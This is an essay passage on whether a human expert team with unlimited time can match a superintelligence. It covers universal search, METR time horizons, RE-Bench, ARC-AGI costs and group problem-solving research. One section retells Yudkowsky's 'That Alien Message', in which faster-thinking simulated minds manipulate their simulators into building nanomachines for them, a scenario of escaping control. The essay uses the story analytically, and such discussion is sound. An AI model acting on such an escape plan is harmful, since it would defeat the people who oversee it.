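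In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand. It raises the question of whether a team that follows the machine's program has solved the problem, or only the program has. But the definition does not require understanding, and the machine follows the same rules as the team.

### Levin's universal search

Even if the team has no right to a copy of the machine's program, as a supporter of the definition might argue, it doesn't need one. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, a young Soviet mathematician, devised a procedure that solves any solvable problem whose answers a fixed routine can check. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov found the idea rather abstract. Levin published it after he got into trouble with the authorities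 and friends advised him to print everything he had while he still could.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) first explains the procedure for two methods that solve the same problem. If nobody knows which is faster, one can alternate between them and stop when either finishes. Each runs at half speed, so this takes at most twice as long as running the faster method alone.

Levin's search does this with all possible programs. Because there are infinitely many, it weights them by length, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments, and a program that is l bits long gets a share of 2^(−l) of the time. Whenever a program produces an output, the search checks whether it solves the problem and discards it if it doesn't. Many programs print nonsense and others run forever, but neither kind can block the search because the rest keep running. If p is any program that solves the problem,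 then, roughly,

**time for the search ≤ 2^(length of p in bits) × time for p, including the check**

Suppose the best program is 40 bits long and takes one second to run. The factor is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, so the search takes up to about 35,000 years. One more bit doubles that to 70,000 years. Forty bits is only enough for five typed characters, and for a program of 1,000 characters, the factor has more than 2,400 digits.

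The search's speed depends heavily on how it divides its time among programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a simpler variant that runs the first program on every second step, the second program on every second remaining step, and so on. The hundredth program then gets 2^(−100) of the time. In a list sorted by length, a 40-bit program might be around the trillionth, so its share would be one part in 2 to the power of a trillion. Levin's weighting by length is much better, though Hutter notes that the slowdown factor is still too large for the search to be usable in this form.

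None of this matters to a team with unlimited time. People could follow the short instructions for the search on paper without knowing anything about the subject of the problem. Mathematics has an even simpler method, which Turing had already described in 1936. His machine works through all possible proofs in order, so it eventually reaches every provable formula. Under the expert-team definition, people who have never studied mathematics could therefore match any machine on any theorem, provided they can follow rules and never stop.

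The same difficulty arises for AI models that have a reliable way to check their answers. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) argue that with unlimited time, such a model can get the best possible results by brute force, without any learning or insight. They want to measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computation instead.

They also calculate how much experience can help. Training can speed up a search by at most a factor of 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information that the training data share with the solution. In the 40-bit example, training that supplied 30 of the bits would leave a factor of 2^10, cutting the search from 35,000 years to about 17 minutes. On this account, learning only makes a solver faster, so a comparison that ignores time ignores everything the solver has learned.

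The search needs a way to check answers. People can use a rule book to check whether a proof is valid or whether a theory's predictions agree with measured values, but not whether a novel is any good. A machine might therefore beat humans on a problem like writing a good novel, but it would be hard to show that the machine had solved it.

### Rules to stop the team from winning this way

The most obvious repair is to limit the time. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year lasts 288 million seconds, so a person doing one operation a second could complete about one seven-hundredth of a fragment. This rules out running the program alone by hand. But a limit on years isn't enough if the team can be of any size. In 5,000 years, roughly the time since the invention of writing, eight billion people working without rest or delay could produce about six billion fragments, around as much text as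 the English Wikipedia contains. The rule would also have to limit the number of people or account for how badly eight billion people would coordinate.

A time limit also makes speed count again, as the deadline did in the pocket calculator example. The result would then depend on facts about people that have nothing to do with the machine. If medicine doubled the length of a working life, some machines would no longer count as smarter than humans.

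Another repair keeps the unlimited time but forbids the team to carry out any program it did not devise. This excludes the machine's own program but not Levin's search, since a human devised that. The rule would also have to forbid exhaustive search, which is hard to separate from ordinary mathematics because mathematicians often try cases one after another. Experts also rely constantly on methods they did not devise, as when a statistician fits a curve using a textbook procedure. If the rule also applied to machines, most would fail it, because their developers supplied much or all of the program.

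A narrower rule would forbid only machine A's program. The team could then change one unimportant line and run the modified program. To prevent this, the rule would have to define when two programs are essentially the same, but no general method can decide even whether two programs always give the same output.

The third repair is to forbid the team to build computers, so that it can't build AI systems to solve the problem. Maguire and colleagues argue that humanity can take credit for such systems. Within two years of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, people had built AlphaGo Zero, which beat the original version by 100 games to 0. Maguire and colleagues argue that as long as humanity can keep improving on the best program, it must have knowledge of Go that the program lacks. They see a program's victory over a person as a victory of many people's stored work over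 one individual.

People can build a better player without knowing more about the game, so this argument does not rule out a human-built machine that is smarter than humanity. A coach can train an athlete who runs faster than the coach ever could. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and its developers could improve the learning method without knowing which moves were best.

Forbidding computers would rule out a lot of ordinary expert work, since experts in many fields now use them every day. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to check a large number of cases. Under the ban, their proof wouldn't count as a human team's work. The ban also wouldn't stop a team from executing a program by hand, because a room full of people passing notes according to fixed rules is a computer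 in every sense that matters to the objection.

### Whether human minds are universal

Even if rules stopped the team from running programs blindly, the definition would still need a problem that people could never solve by thinking. The physicist David Deutsch believes there are no such problems, at least where the solution is an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. People may be slow and have small memories, but they can make up for both with tools. Deutsch compares the belief that some explanations are forever beyond people to belief in the supernatural.

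This claim is much stronger than Turing's. Being able to carry out instructions doesn't imply being able to form the necessary ideas. A person who can run any program may still have no way to find the right one except by trying them all. An ant's nervous system might also be able to carry out simple logical steps, but that wouldn't show that ants could learn physics.

Levin sees some evidence for the more demanding kind of universality. Human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so he infers that they must have some efficient and fairly general way of guessing. He adds that people largely agree about which ideas are neat and which cumbersome, which would help if the shortest programs are the ones to try first. He admits that this is "just a feeling". It is an open question whether there is a search algorithm so good that no other could beat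 it tenfold, even on a selected infinite set of cases. If there were, and human brains used something close to it, a machine could gain little from a better method and would have to rely on taking its steps faster.

Much of the dispute concerns a comparison with chimpanzees, which could never launch rockets as human civilisation does, however long they tried. Supporters of universality think there is no similar gap above humans. They expect a superintelligence to do in a day what would take people centuries, but they can't think of anything useful it could do that people never could. Critics reply that a chimpanzee comparing itself with an ant might also have concluded that there was no such gap above chimpanzees, and that people are badly placed to list the ideas they can't have.

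Differences between people raise a further difficulty. If some adults could never learn quantum mechanics, even with perfect teachers and endless time, the threshold of universality would have to fall somewhere within the human range, which looks like a strange coincidence. Some supporters answer that anybody with a healthy brain could learn it eventually, and that most people give up because it isn't worth the effort. Another answer is that the coincidence is to be expected, because the first species to cross the threshold would build a civilisation almost immediately by the standards of evolution, and its members would still be close to the threshold when they began to wonder about it. But this second answer also suggests that humans are about the least intelligent creatures able to build a civilisation, so it gives no reason to think that they are near the top of any scale.

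A system can also be "universal" only within a limited domain. Decimal digits are universal for whole numbers because they can express every one of them, but they can't express one half without a decimal point or a fraction bar. A mind might be universal in the same limited way and be unable to notice what it was missing.

A thought experiment gives the human side everything the definition allows. Suppose a woman lives in a simulated world with eternal youth, endless resources and every book ever written. The world has an exit that a far more intelligent being would quickly notice. She may bring in as many companions as she likes, but none more intelligent than she is. She will eventually get out if Deutsch is right, but may search forever if he is wrong. She could also have children, and over enough generations some of her descendants might be much more intelligent than she is. Likewise,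 the distant descendants of chimpanzees might launch rockets. The expert-team definition therefore needs to require that the team stay human, because over unlimited time one species can evolve into another.

The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view to Deutsch. In a 1989 paper he called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A rat's mind may be closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to things that people can. McGinn thinks the human mind is closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He doesn't consider that property supernatural, since a different kind of mind might find it ordinary. If he is right, even an expert team with unlimited time couldn't find the property, because the team would lack the necessary concept.

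Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn's comparison with monkeys. Monkeys are not puzzled by electrons, because they can't understand any question about them, but people do seem to understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. This weakens McGinn's analogy but doesn't refute him, since understanding a question doesn't guarantee that one can understand its answer.

Cognitive closure helps the expert-team definition only if solving a problem requires understanding the solution. People who could never grasp some concept could still run the machine's program by hand and write out its answer. If the answer were a formal proof, they could also check it. Whether the definition can ever apply to a machine may depend on whether producing a solution that no one on the team could understand counts as solving the problem.

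### An ant with galaxies of notebooks

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, takes the argument from execution by hand to an extreme by imagining an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. Such an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but none has ever existed, the understanding would be in the notebooks and not in the ant, and someone would have had to set the ant up to use them well. Humans don't have unlimited time or paper either, so their ability in principle to run any program is no reason to expect them to understand whatever a machine understands.

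The ant example also suggests that the definition favors the weaker side far too much. If ants may have unlimited notebooks, humans are not smarter than ants by this definition. Someone who accepts the argument about the human team should accept this conclusion too, or explain what people have that the ant doesn't. The best candidate is probably the ability to follow written instructions, but a suitably trained ant would need only enough of that ability to carry out one very small step at a time.

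The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that philosophers focus too much on what is computable and too little on what is feasible. In a 2011 essay he considered a program that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation up to a fixed length. Such a program could in principle pass any conversational test of that length, and the table is finite, so the task is computable. But for conversations of 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, the table would need about 10^1477 entries, while the observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms. For Aaronson, the interesting question is whether a compact and efficient program could do the same thing.

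Computer scientists judge whether a method is practical by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one method for a problem with n items takes n^3 steps and another takes 2^n. For 100 items, a computer that does a billion steps a second finishes the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. Both methods eventually finish, so if time were unlimited, discovering the faster one would not count as an advance, and neither would the decades of work that made computer chess feasible.

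Steep growth also limits machines. If a problem with n items takes 2^n steps, a solver a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that some problems are too hard for any solver, including a superintelligence. The technology writer Ramez Naam has used similar reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion.

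*Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that such results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that solvers in practice often need neither an exact answer nor a method that handles the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is a standard hard problem, yet programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A solver can also change the problem, as when a warehouse owner puts markers on the floor so that robots don't need good vision. A machine with better shortcuts could therefore stay far ahead of any human team for as long as the universe lasts, even though both face the same mathematical limits.

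### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could be far ahead of people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it is best at work that can be split into parts, and adding minds or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in kind. It can do intellectual work that people can't in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

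The expert-team definition excludes speed and collective superintelligence almost by design, because the team has unlimited time and can be any size. Only a quality superintelligence could meet it. But Bostrom notes that humans can solve every computable problem by slowly working through the steps of a program. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a forum discussion of his book, asks whether a quality superintelligence is then anything more than a very fast one.

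With unlimited time, a person could perhaps match a quality superintelligence in principle by doing its calculations by hand, but in practice the difference is huge. To produce ten word-fragments a second this way, a person would have to perform two trillion operations a second. Someone whose mind ran a million times faster than normal would still take more than two days to produce a single fragment. That person would only be imitating, with enormous effort, the better way of thinking that gives a quality superintelligence its results.

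Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach clarifies the problem with unlimited time. A system's direct reach covers the tasks it can do as it is, and this differs among the three forms of superintelligence. Its indirect reach also includes the tasks it could do by first creating other systems. A speed superintelligence could spend a few subjective centuries designing a quality superintelligence and then give it the problem, so all three forms have the same indirect reach. Bostrom adds that present-day humans have it too, if they can eventually build a superintelligence.

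An expert team that has unlimited time and may use any method can do everything within its indirect reach, including solving problems by building a machine that solves them. If people built machine A, its existence is evidence that A was within human reach, along with every problem it can solve. The expert-team definition therefore covers more than direct reach, which is what experts can work out for themselves, even though it seems to be about direct reach alone.

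## Whether faster counts as smarter

A human team with unlimited time can carry out every step of any machine's program, so a usable test has to limit the time. The result then depends on the limit, since a machine may beat every expert in the first hour but lose to most of them by the end of the week.

### Two curves and their crossing point

Suppose a person and a machine work separately on the same task, and H(b) and M(b) are the best scores the human and the machine have reached after spending a budget b, in hours or in money. If the two curves cross, which side scores higher depends on whether the test's budget is below or above the crossing point.

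Suppose a machine scores 40 points after one hour and gains 5 more each time the time allowed doubles, while a person scores 10 and gains 20 with each doubling. The machine leads 45 to 30 after two hours, they tie at 50 after four, and the person leads 70 to 55 after eight.

Running the same machine on hardware eight times as fast is worth three doublings, so it scores 15 points more at every budget, but the crossing point moves only from four hours to eight. Moving it to 2,048 hours, about one working year, would require hardware 2^27 (about 134 million) times as fast as the original. A larger gain per doubling would help far more. If the machine also gained 20 points per doubling, it would keep its 30-point lead however large the budget.

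The expert-team definition compares what the machine reaches within a budget b with what the team would reach in unlimited time, rather than comparing their curves at a shared budget. A machine therefore doesn't meet the definition if the team would eventually catch up, even if that took a thousand years.

### Research engineering at 2, 8 and 32 hours

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, measured two such curves in November 2024. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven machine-learning research tasks that each take an expert several hours. In one, the solver is given a script that fine-tunes a language model in 300 seconds and has to make the script run faster. Others involve writing fast code for graphics chips or using small experiments to predict the result of a larger one.

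METR collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts, who had eight hours each. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means as good as a human expert's reference solution.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. METR also reported that the agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. As with the imaginary machine, this speed helped a lot early on and much less later.

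The experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people, and the agents' score is the best of many shorter attempts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the procedure for a later model, which made 24 two-hour attempts at each task. Google repeatedly drew random batches of 16 attempts, or 32 hours' worth, and recorded the highest score in each batch. In one task the agent doesn't get a score while it works, so it can't pick its best attempt, and Google used the average score instead.

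The human curve beyond eight hours probably understates what people can do, because it is based on the best of several separate attempts. An expert with 32 hours could build on what she found in the first eight, and four experts who compared notes could avoid repeating one another's mistakes.

Later models have done much better. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported that the model performed about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile when both had eight hours. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported an average score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but Google had tested the older model on only five of the seven tasks because the other two need internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut the 300-second script to 47 seconds, half the time of the human reference solution, though that solution isn't the best that people can do.

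METR counts a model's run as a success if it reaches the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 62% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 97%. So by early 2026 the best models almost always did at least as well on these tasks as an average expert does in a working day. Experts might move ahead again if they had longer, such as a month, but we can't tell from METR's data because its experts stopped after eight hours.

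### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They credit Ngo, who originated the t-AGI framework, with the idea of measuring AI by how long tasks take humans.

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes three seconds, and making a trading simulation run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

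An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

**odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β**

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

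Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1 and 5^0.86 is about 4. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon then has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

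METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But METR leaves the agents' working time out of the horizon calculation, so a model could double its speed without changing its horizon.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, but gives its horizon only as "at least 16 hours" and warns that the current tasks can't reliably measure longer ones.

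The 16-hour limit comes from a shortage of long tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including enough that the model fails. Suppose the set had 20 tasks of 16 hours and none longer, and that β stayed at 0.86. A model that solved 12 of the 20 would get a horizon of about 26 hours, and one that solved 15 would get about 57. Solving three more tasks would more than double the horizon, and both horizons would be longer than any task in the test.

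Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

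The choice of people matters even more. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. METR therefore compares its horizons with what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do.

A team with unlimited time is a far stronger comparator than either. All the timed human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used add up to 2,529 hours, little more than one person's working year. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, 30,000 experts would work for ten years on a single problem, which is about 240,000 times as many hours. A task has a measured length only if somebody has completed it, so even a model that succeeded at every timed task would have solved nothing that people can't.

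### Paying for a score

When the scores of machines and people are plotted against money spent, the curves can cross in different places and move quickly. OpenAI's o3 beat the average person on the ARC-AGI puzzles in late 2024, but at several hundred times the cost. Its 1,024 attempts at each puzzle produced about 57 million word fragments. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, so about 170 times as many attempts raised its score by about 12 percentage points.

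The $3,000 that o3 needed for each puzzle would have paid about 600 people to attempt it, and far fewer might have been enough to solve it. In the study that measured the human average, Solim LeGris and colleagues found that 790 of the 800 public puzzles had each been solved by at least one participant. For the same money, a group of people would probably have beaten o3 if the group could tell which member was right.

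By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on puzzles of the same kind at $0.52 each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is about a tenth of what a person costs and nearly 6,000 times cheaper than o3, which had cost more than a person little more than a year earlier.

Mowshowitz also quotes a proposal to judge models by what they can do with a set budget, such as $1,000 of computing. This would at least prevent companies from comparing an expensive run of one model with a cheap run of another. But the result would then depend on prices, so a machine could fall behind people because electricity became more expensive, even if its abilities stayed the same.

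### Correspondence chess and slow engines

Gwern Branwen has argued that early chess programs did best against humans in fast games and worst in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The more time both sides had, the further ahead the humans were. If this is right, more thinking time does not always help the weaker side catch up.

His explanation is that people searched fewer moves but chose them much better. An average chess position offers about 35 legal moves. To look one move further ahead for each side, a program that examines all of them must search 35 × 35, or 1,225, times as many positions. An expert who considers only the three most promising moves in each position must search nine times as many. With 1,225 times as long to think, the program can look one move further ahead and the expert about three. Real programs could safely skip many moves, which made the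 difference smaller, but players who selected moves well still gained more from each extra hour.

Branwen adds that such curves may cross once but don't cross repeatedly, so a solver that gains less from extra time eventually falls behind for good. He doubts that any time limit would have made the programs before Deep Blue superhuman.

The comparison changes if only the program gets extra time. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers had ratings of about 2400 to 2500, hundreds of points below Kasparov. If such a program could run for months while Kasparov had minutes, it might have matched him, and could then be called superhuman but slow. Branwen wasn't sure it would have matched him, since a home computer of the time might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, and a search that runs out of memory gains little from more time.

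With unlimited time and memory, the program and the expert would play equally well, because both could follow every line of play to its end. They would still be far apart in strength at any time limit that anybody could observe. Today's programs are stronger than people at every practical time limit, and correspondence players may use them.

Language models don't always catch up either, even with more tries. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. More attempts would help on the tasks where it sometimes succeeded. They might also produce an occasional success on the tasks it never solved, since METR makes only about six attempts at each, but some of these may require something the model lacks and can't gain by trying again.

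### A century's work in a week

A machine that did a century's work in a week would be working about 5,200 times as fast as people. Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence if it otherwise thought like a human. For most practical purposes, it would be superhuman. It would already have tried a competing company's ideas, and it could deliver a vaccine in a week, soon enough to stop an epidemic, when people would need a century. This advantage can't count under the expert-team definition because the definition's problems can't have deadlines, even though nearly all practical problems do.

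Adding people doesn't always make up for a lack of speed. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals the next fault. On such a task, a team of a thousand may be hardly faster than one person. Hiring more people therefore would not let the team do in a week what a machine could do by taking each step 5,200 times as fast.

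Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* makes a vivid case for treating speed as superhuman ability. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one per second, in a pattern that turns out to be a message. About four million signals arrive over a month and a half, then they stop for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers spend those years working out what the pattern represents. When more messages arrive, they deduce much of the physics of the universe they came from.

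The senders are rather unintelligent aliens who are running the human world as a simulation on their computer. Over many generations, the humans learn the aliens' psychology, gain access to their internet and persuade one of them to mix some chemicals, which form tiny machines under human control. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, so the humans live about 60 billion times as fast. Yudkowsky argues that people make very poor use of their observations, and that a mind with enough time to think about each one could learn far more from them. He claims that a superintelligence could think of general relativity as one possible theory by the third video frame of a falling apple.

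The story is also a good test of the expert-team definition. Its humans think the aliens' scientists could build a technological civilisation too, in perhaps tens of thousands of years. If so, given unlimited time, the aliens might solve everything the humans solved. The humans would then not be smarter than the aliens under the definition, even though the humans outwit them within three days.

But Yudkowsky says outright that the humans in the story are also cleverer than the aliens, and there are a great many of them, with an Einstein in every thousand. He therefore hasn't shown that speed alone would be enough. If the aliens were running one slow-witted man at 60 billion times normal speed, he might make no progress in the half a billion years.

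Some people object that speed adds no new ability, since a faster mind reaches the same answers sooner, including the wrong ones. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would produce human insights at any speed. Speed also can't shorten the wait for evidence. Suppose a research project takes ten years, eight for thinking and two for waiting while cells grow. A scientist who thought 5,200 times as fast would finish the thinking in about 13 hours but still need the two years, so the project would go only about five times as fast.

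Yudkowsky would probably be right to reply that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. Still, the physicists in his own story work for ten years without managing to choose between two main theories of the first message. The first 128 signals of the second message, which take just over two minutes, then count heavily against one of those theories.

The case for speed is weakest where it assumes that a century of thinking produces a century's work. Human research achieves this, more or less, because people learn as they go, write down what they find and train successors who start from there. The RE-Bench agents of 2024 could write and test solutions ten times as fast as the experts but still lost to them over 32 hours. Running those agents 5,200 times as fast would mostly have made them stop improving sooner. The case is much stronger for a machine that can build on its own results for as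 long as people can. To anyone who could not wait a century for the results, it would not matter whether such a machine was doing something new or doing the same work faster.

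## Expert teams and teams of machines

The people in METR's experiments and those who solved the ARC-AGI puzzles worked alone. The expert-team definition instead compares the machine with a team, which is usually harder to beat than one person. How much harder depends on the problem and on how well the members work together.

### What a team adds

Part of a team's advantage is more labour, which doesn't matter when time is unlimited. A team also has more information than any of its members, as the psychologist Norman Maier observed of groups. If a geometer needs a method that a colleague in statistics knows, learning it from the colleague is far quicker than inventing it.

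People are also good at catching each other's mistakes. In a 1932 experiment, the psychologist Marjorie Shaw looked at which suggestions groups rejected while working on problems that none of the groups solved. Most of the rejected suggestions were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

For numerical estimates, a team can take the average. Suppose 100 people guess a weight and each is typically off by 10 kilograms, in a random direction. Their average will typically be off by 1 kilogram, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Kate Gordon found in 1924 that averages of people's weight estimates were more accurate than individual estimates, and that larger groups did better. But averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares. If all 100 people guess 5 kilograms too high, their average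 will also be 5 kilograms too high.

### The truth-wins formula

For problems with a definite solution, psychologists often use a rule called "truth wins". It assumes that a group solves a problem if at least one member can solve it, because the others will recognise the solution when they see it. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, wrote this as a formula:

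**P = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

Here p is the probability that one person solves the problem, n is the number of people and P is the probability that the group solves it. Each person fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the group succeeds in every other case.

If each person independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, a team of five has a 41% chance and a team of forty has a 98.5% chance. If each person has no chance, a team of any size has no chance either. The expert-team definition depends entirely on whether each person's chance is zero or just very small. If it is one in a million, a million people have a 63% chance, and an unlimited supply of people would almost certainly succeed.

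Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, treats the formula as a baseline because it predicts that groups will beat individuals even if the members gain nothing from talking to each other. The formula assumes that members fail independently, which is doubtful for forty people with the same training. It also assumes that a correct solution is easy to recognise, which is reasonable for a river-crossing puzzle but less so for a medical diagnosis.

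The same formula applies to a machine that makes n attempts at a problem, provided something can pick out the correct one. The research group Epoch AI tests machines on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems in total. With a one-in-eight chance on every problem, it should have solved about 11. The machine evidently had a good chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. An average score is therefore not enough to predict how much extra attempts will help, for machines or for people.

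### Solving a problem in stages

The truth-wins formula requires one member to solve the whole problem. Lorge and Solomon also considered problems with several stages, where different members can supply different stages. If the stages are independent, the group's chance is the product of its chances at each stage:

**P = [1 − (1 − p₁)^n] × [1 − (1 − p₂)^n] × …**

Sharing correct steps can make a team much better at solving a problem than any of its members. Suppose a problem has ten stages and each person has a 50% chance of solving each stage. One person solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If four people work separately, the chance that at least one of them solves it is about 0.4%. If they share each correct step before going on to the next, their chance is about 52%.

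Even so, a team of any size will get stuck if there is even one stage that no member can manage. The formula also leaves out a common benefit of teamwork, which is that one member's remark may give another an idea neither would have had alone.

Neither formula accounts for the difficulty of coordinating a team. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and forty people form 780. Members may also wait for one another, repeat work or defer to whoever sounds most confident. A real team can therefore do worse than the truth-wins formula predicts, though it can also do better.

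### Experiments with small groups

Shaw's experiment provides a test of both formulas, though she ran it more than twenty years before Lorge and Solomon published them. She gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a small boat, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. In another, missionaries and cannibals must cross without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries. In the third, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of discs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

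| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Truth-wins prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 33% |

The groups did better than the formula predicts on every puzzle. Lorge and Solomon calculated that chance could easily explain the difference on the husbands puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, but not on the missionaries puzzle, where the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 3%.

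The 21 individual failures on the missionary puzzle don't show that the groups achieved something no individual could. If a tenth of such students could solve the puzzle, 21 of them would all fail about 11% of the time. There were also only five groups. Two of them solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so a few able students may account for most of the result.

Shaw's records of wrong moves also fit the idea that groups mostly pool their members' abilities. In the husbands puzzle, 13 of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the groups did. If 8 in 21 people could find the first move, a group of four would have an 85% chance of including at least one of them, and all five groups would do so about 45% of the time.

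Groups also beat individuals in most of the other early studies that AI Impacts lists. Robert Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them. In 1952 Donald Taylor and William Faust had people play a version of "twenty questions" alone, in pairs and in groups of four. Both pairs and groups of four did better than individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs, contrary to what the formula would suggest.

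A correct member may also fail to persuade the rest. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately, all trying to work out a hidden rule from examples. The groups found correct rules only about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, but they matched the best individual at rejecting rules that did not fit the evidence. This makes sense because one counterexample can refute a rule, while several rules may fit all the examples seen so far.

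Psychologists disagree about what makes one group better than another. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported on 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and playing checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, so the researchers proposed that groups have a general "collective intelligence", much as individuals have an IQ. This intelligence depended only weakly on the members' average or highest individual intelligence, and more on how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking.

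In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data behind this claim and found little support for a single general factor. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also reported three new studies in which members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. But in 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people and again found a general factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill.

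The dispute affects how to choose a team to compete against a machine. If Bates and Gupta are right, the organiser should mainly recruit the cleverest people available, but if Woolley is right, that team could lose to a less brilliant one that works together better. All these experiments used small groups on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about experts who spend years on one problem.

### Kasparov against the World and the Polymath projects

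In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a game of chess over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day for each move, and the World team played whichever move received the most votes. Four young players, including the 15-year-old Irina Krush, recommended moves, and others shared their analysis in a public forum. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

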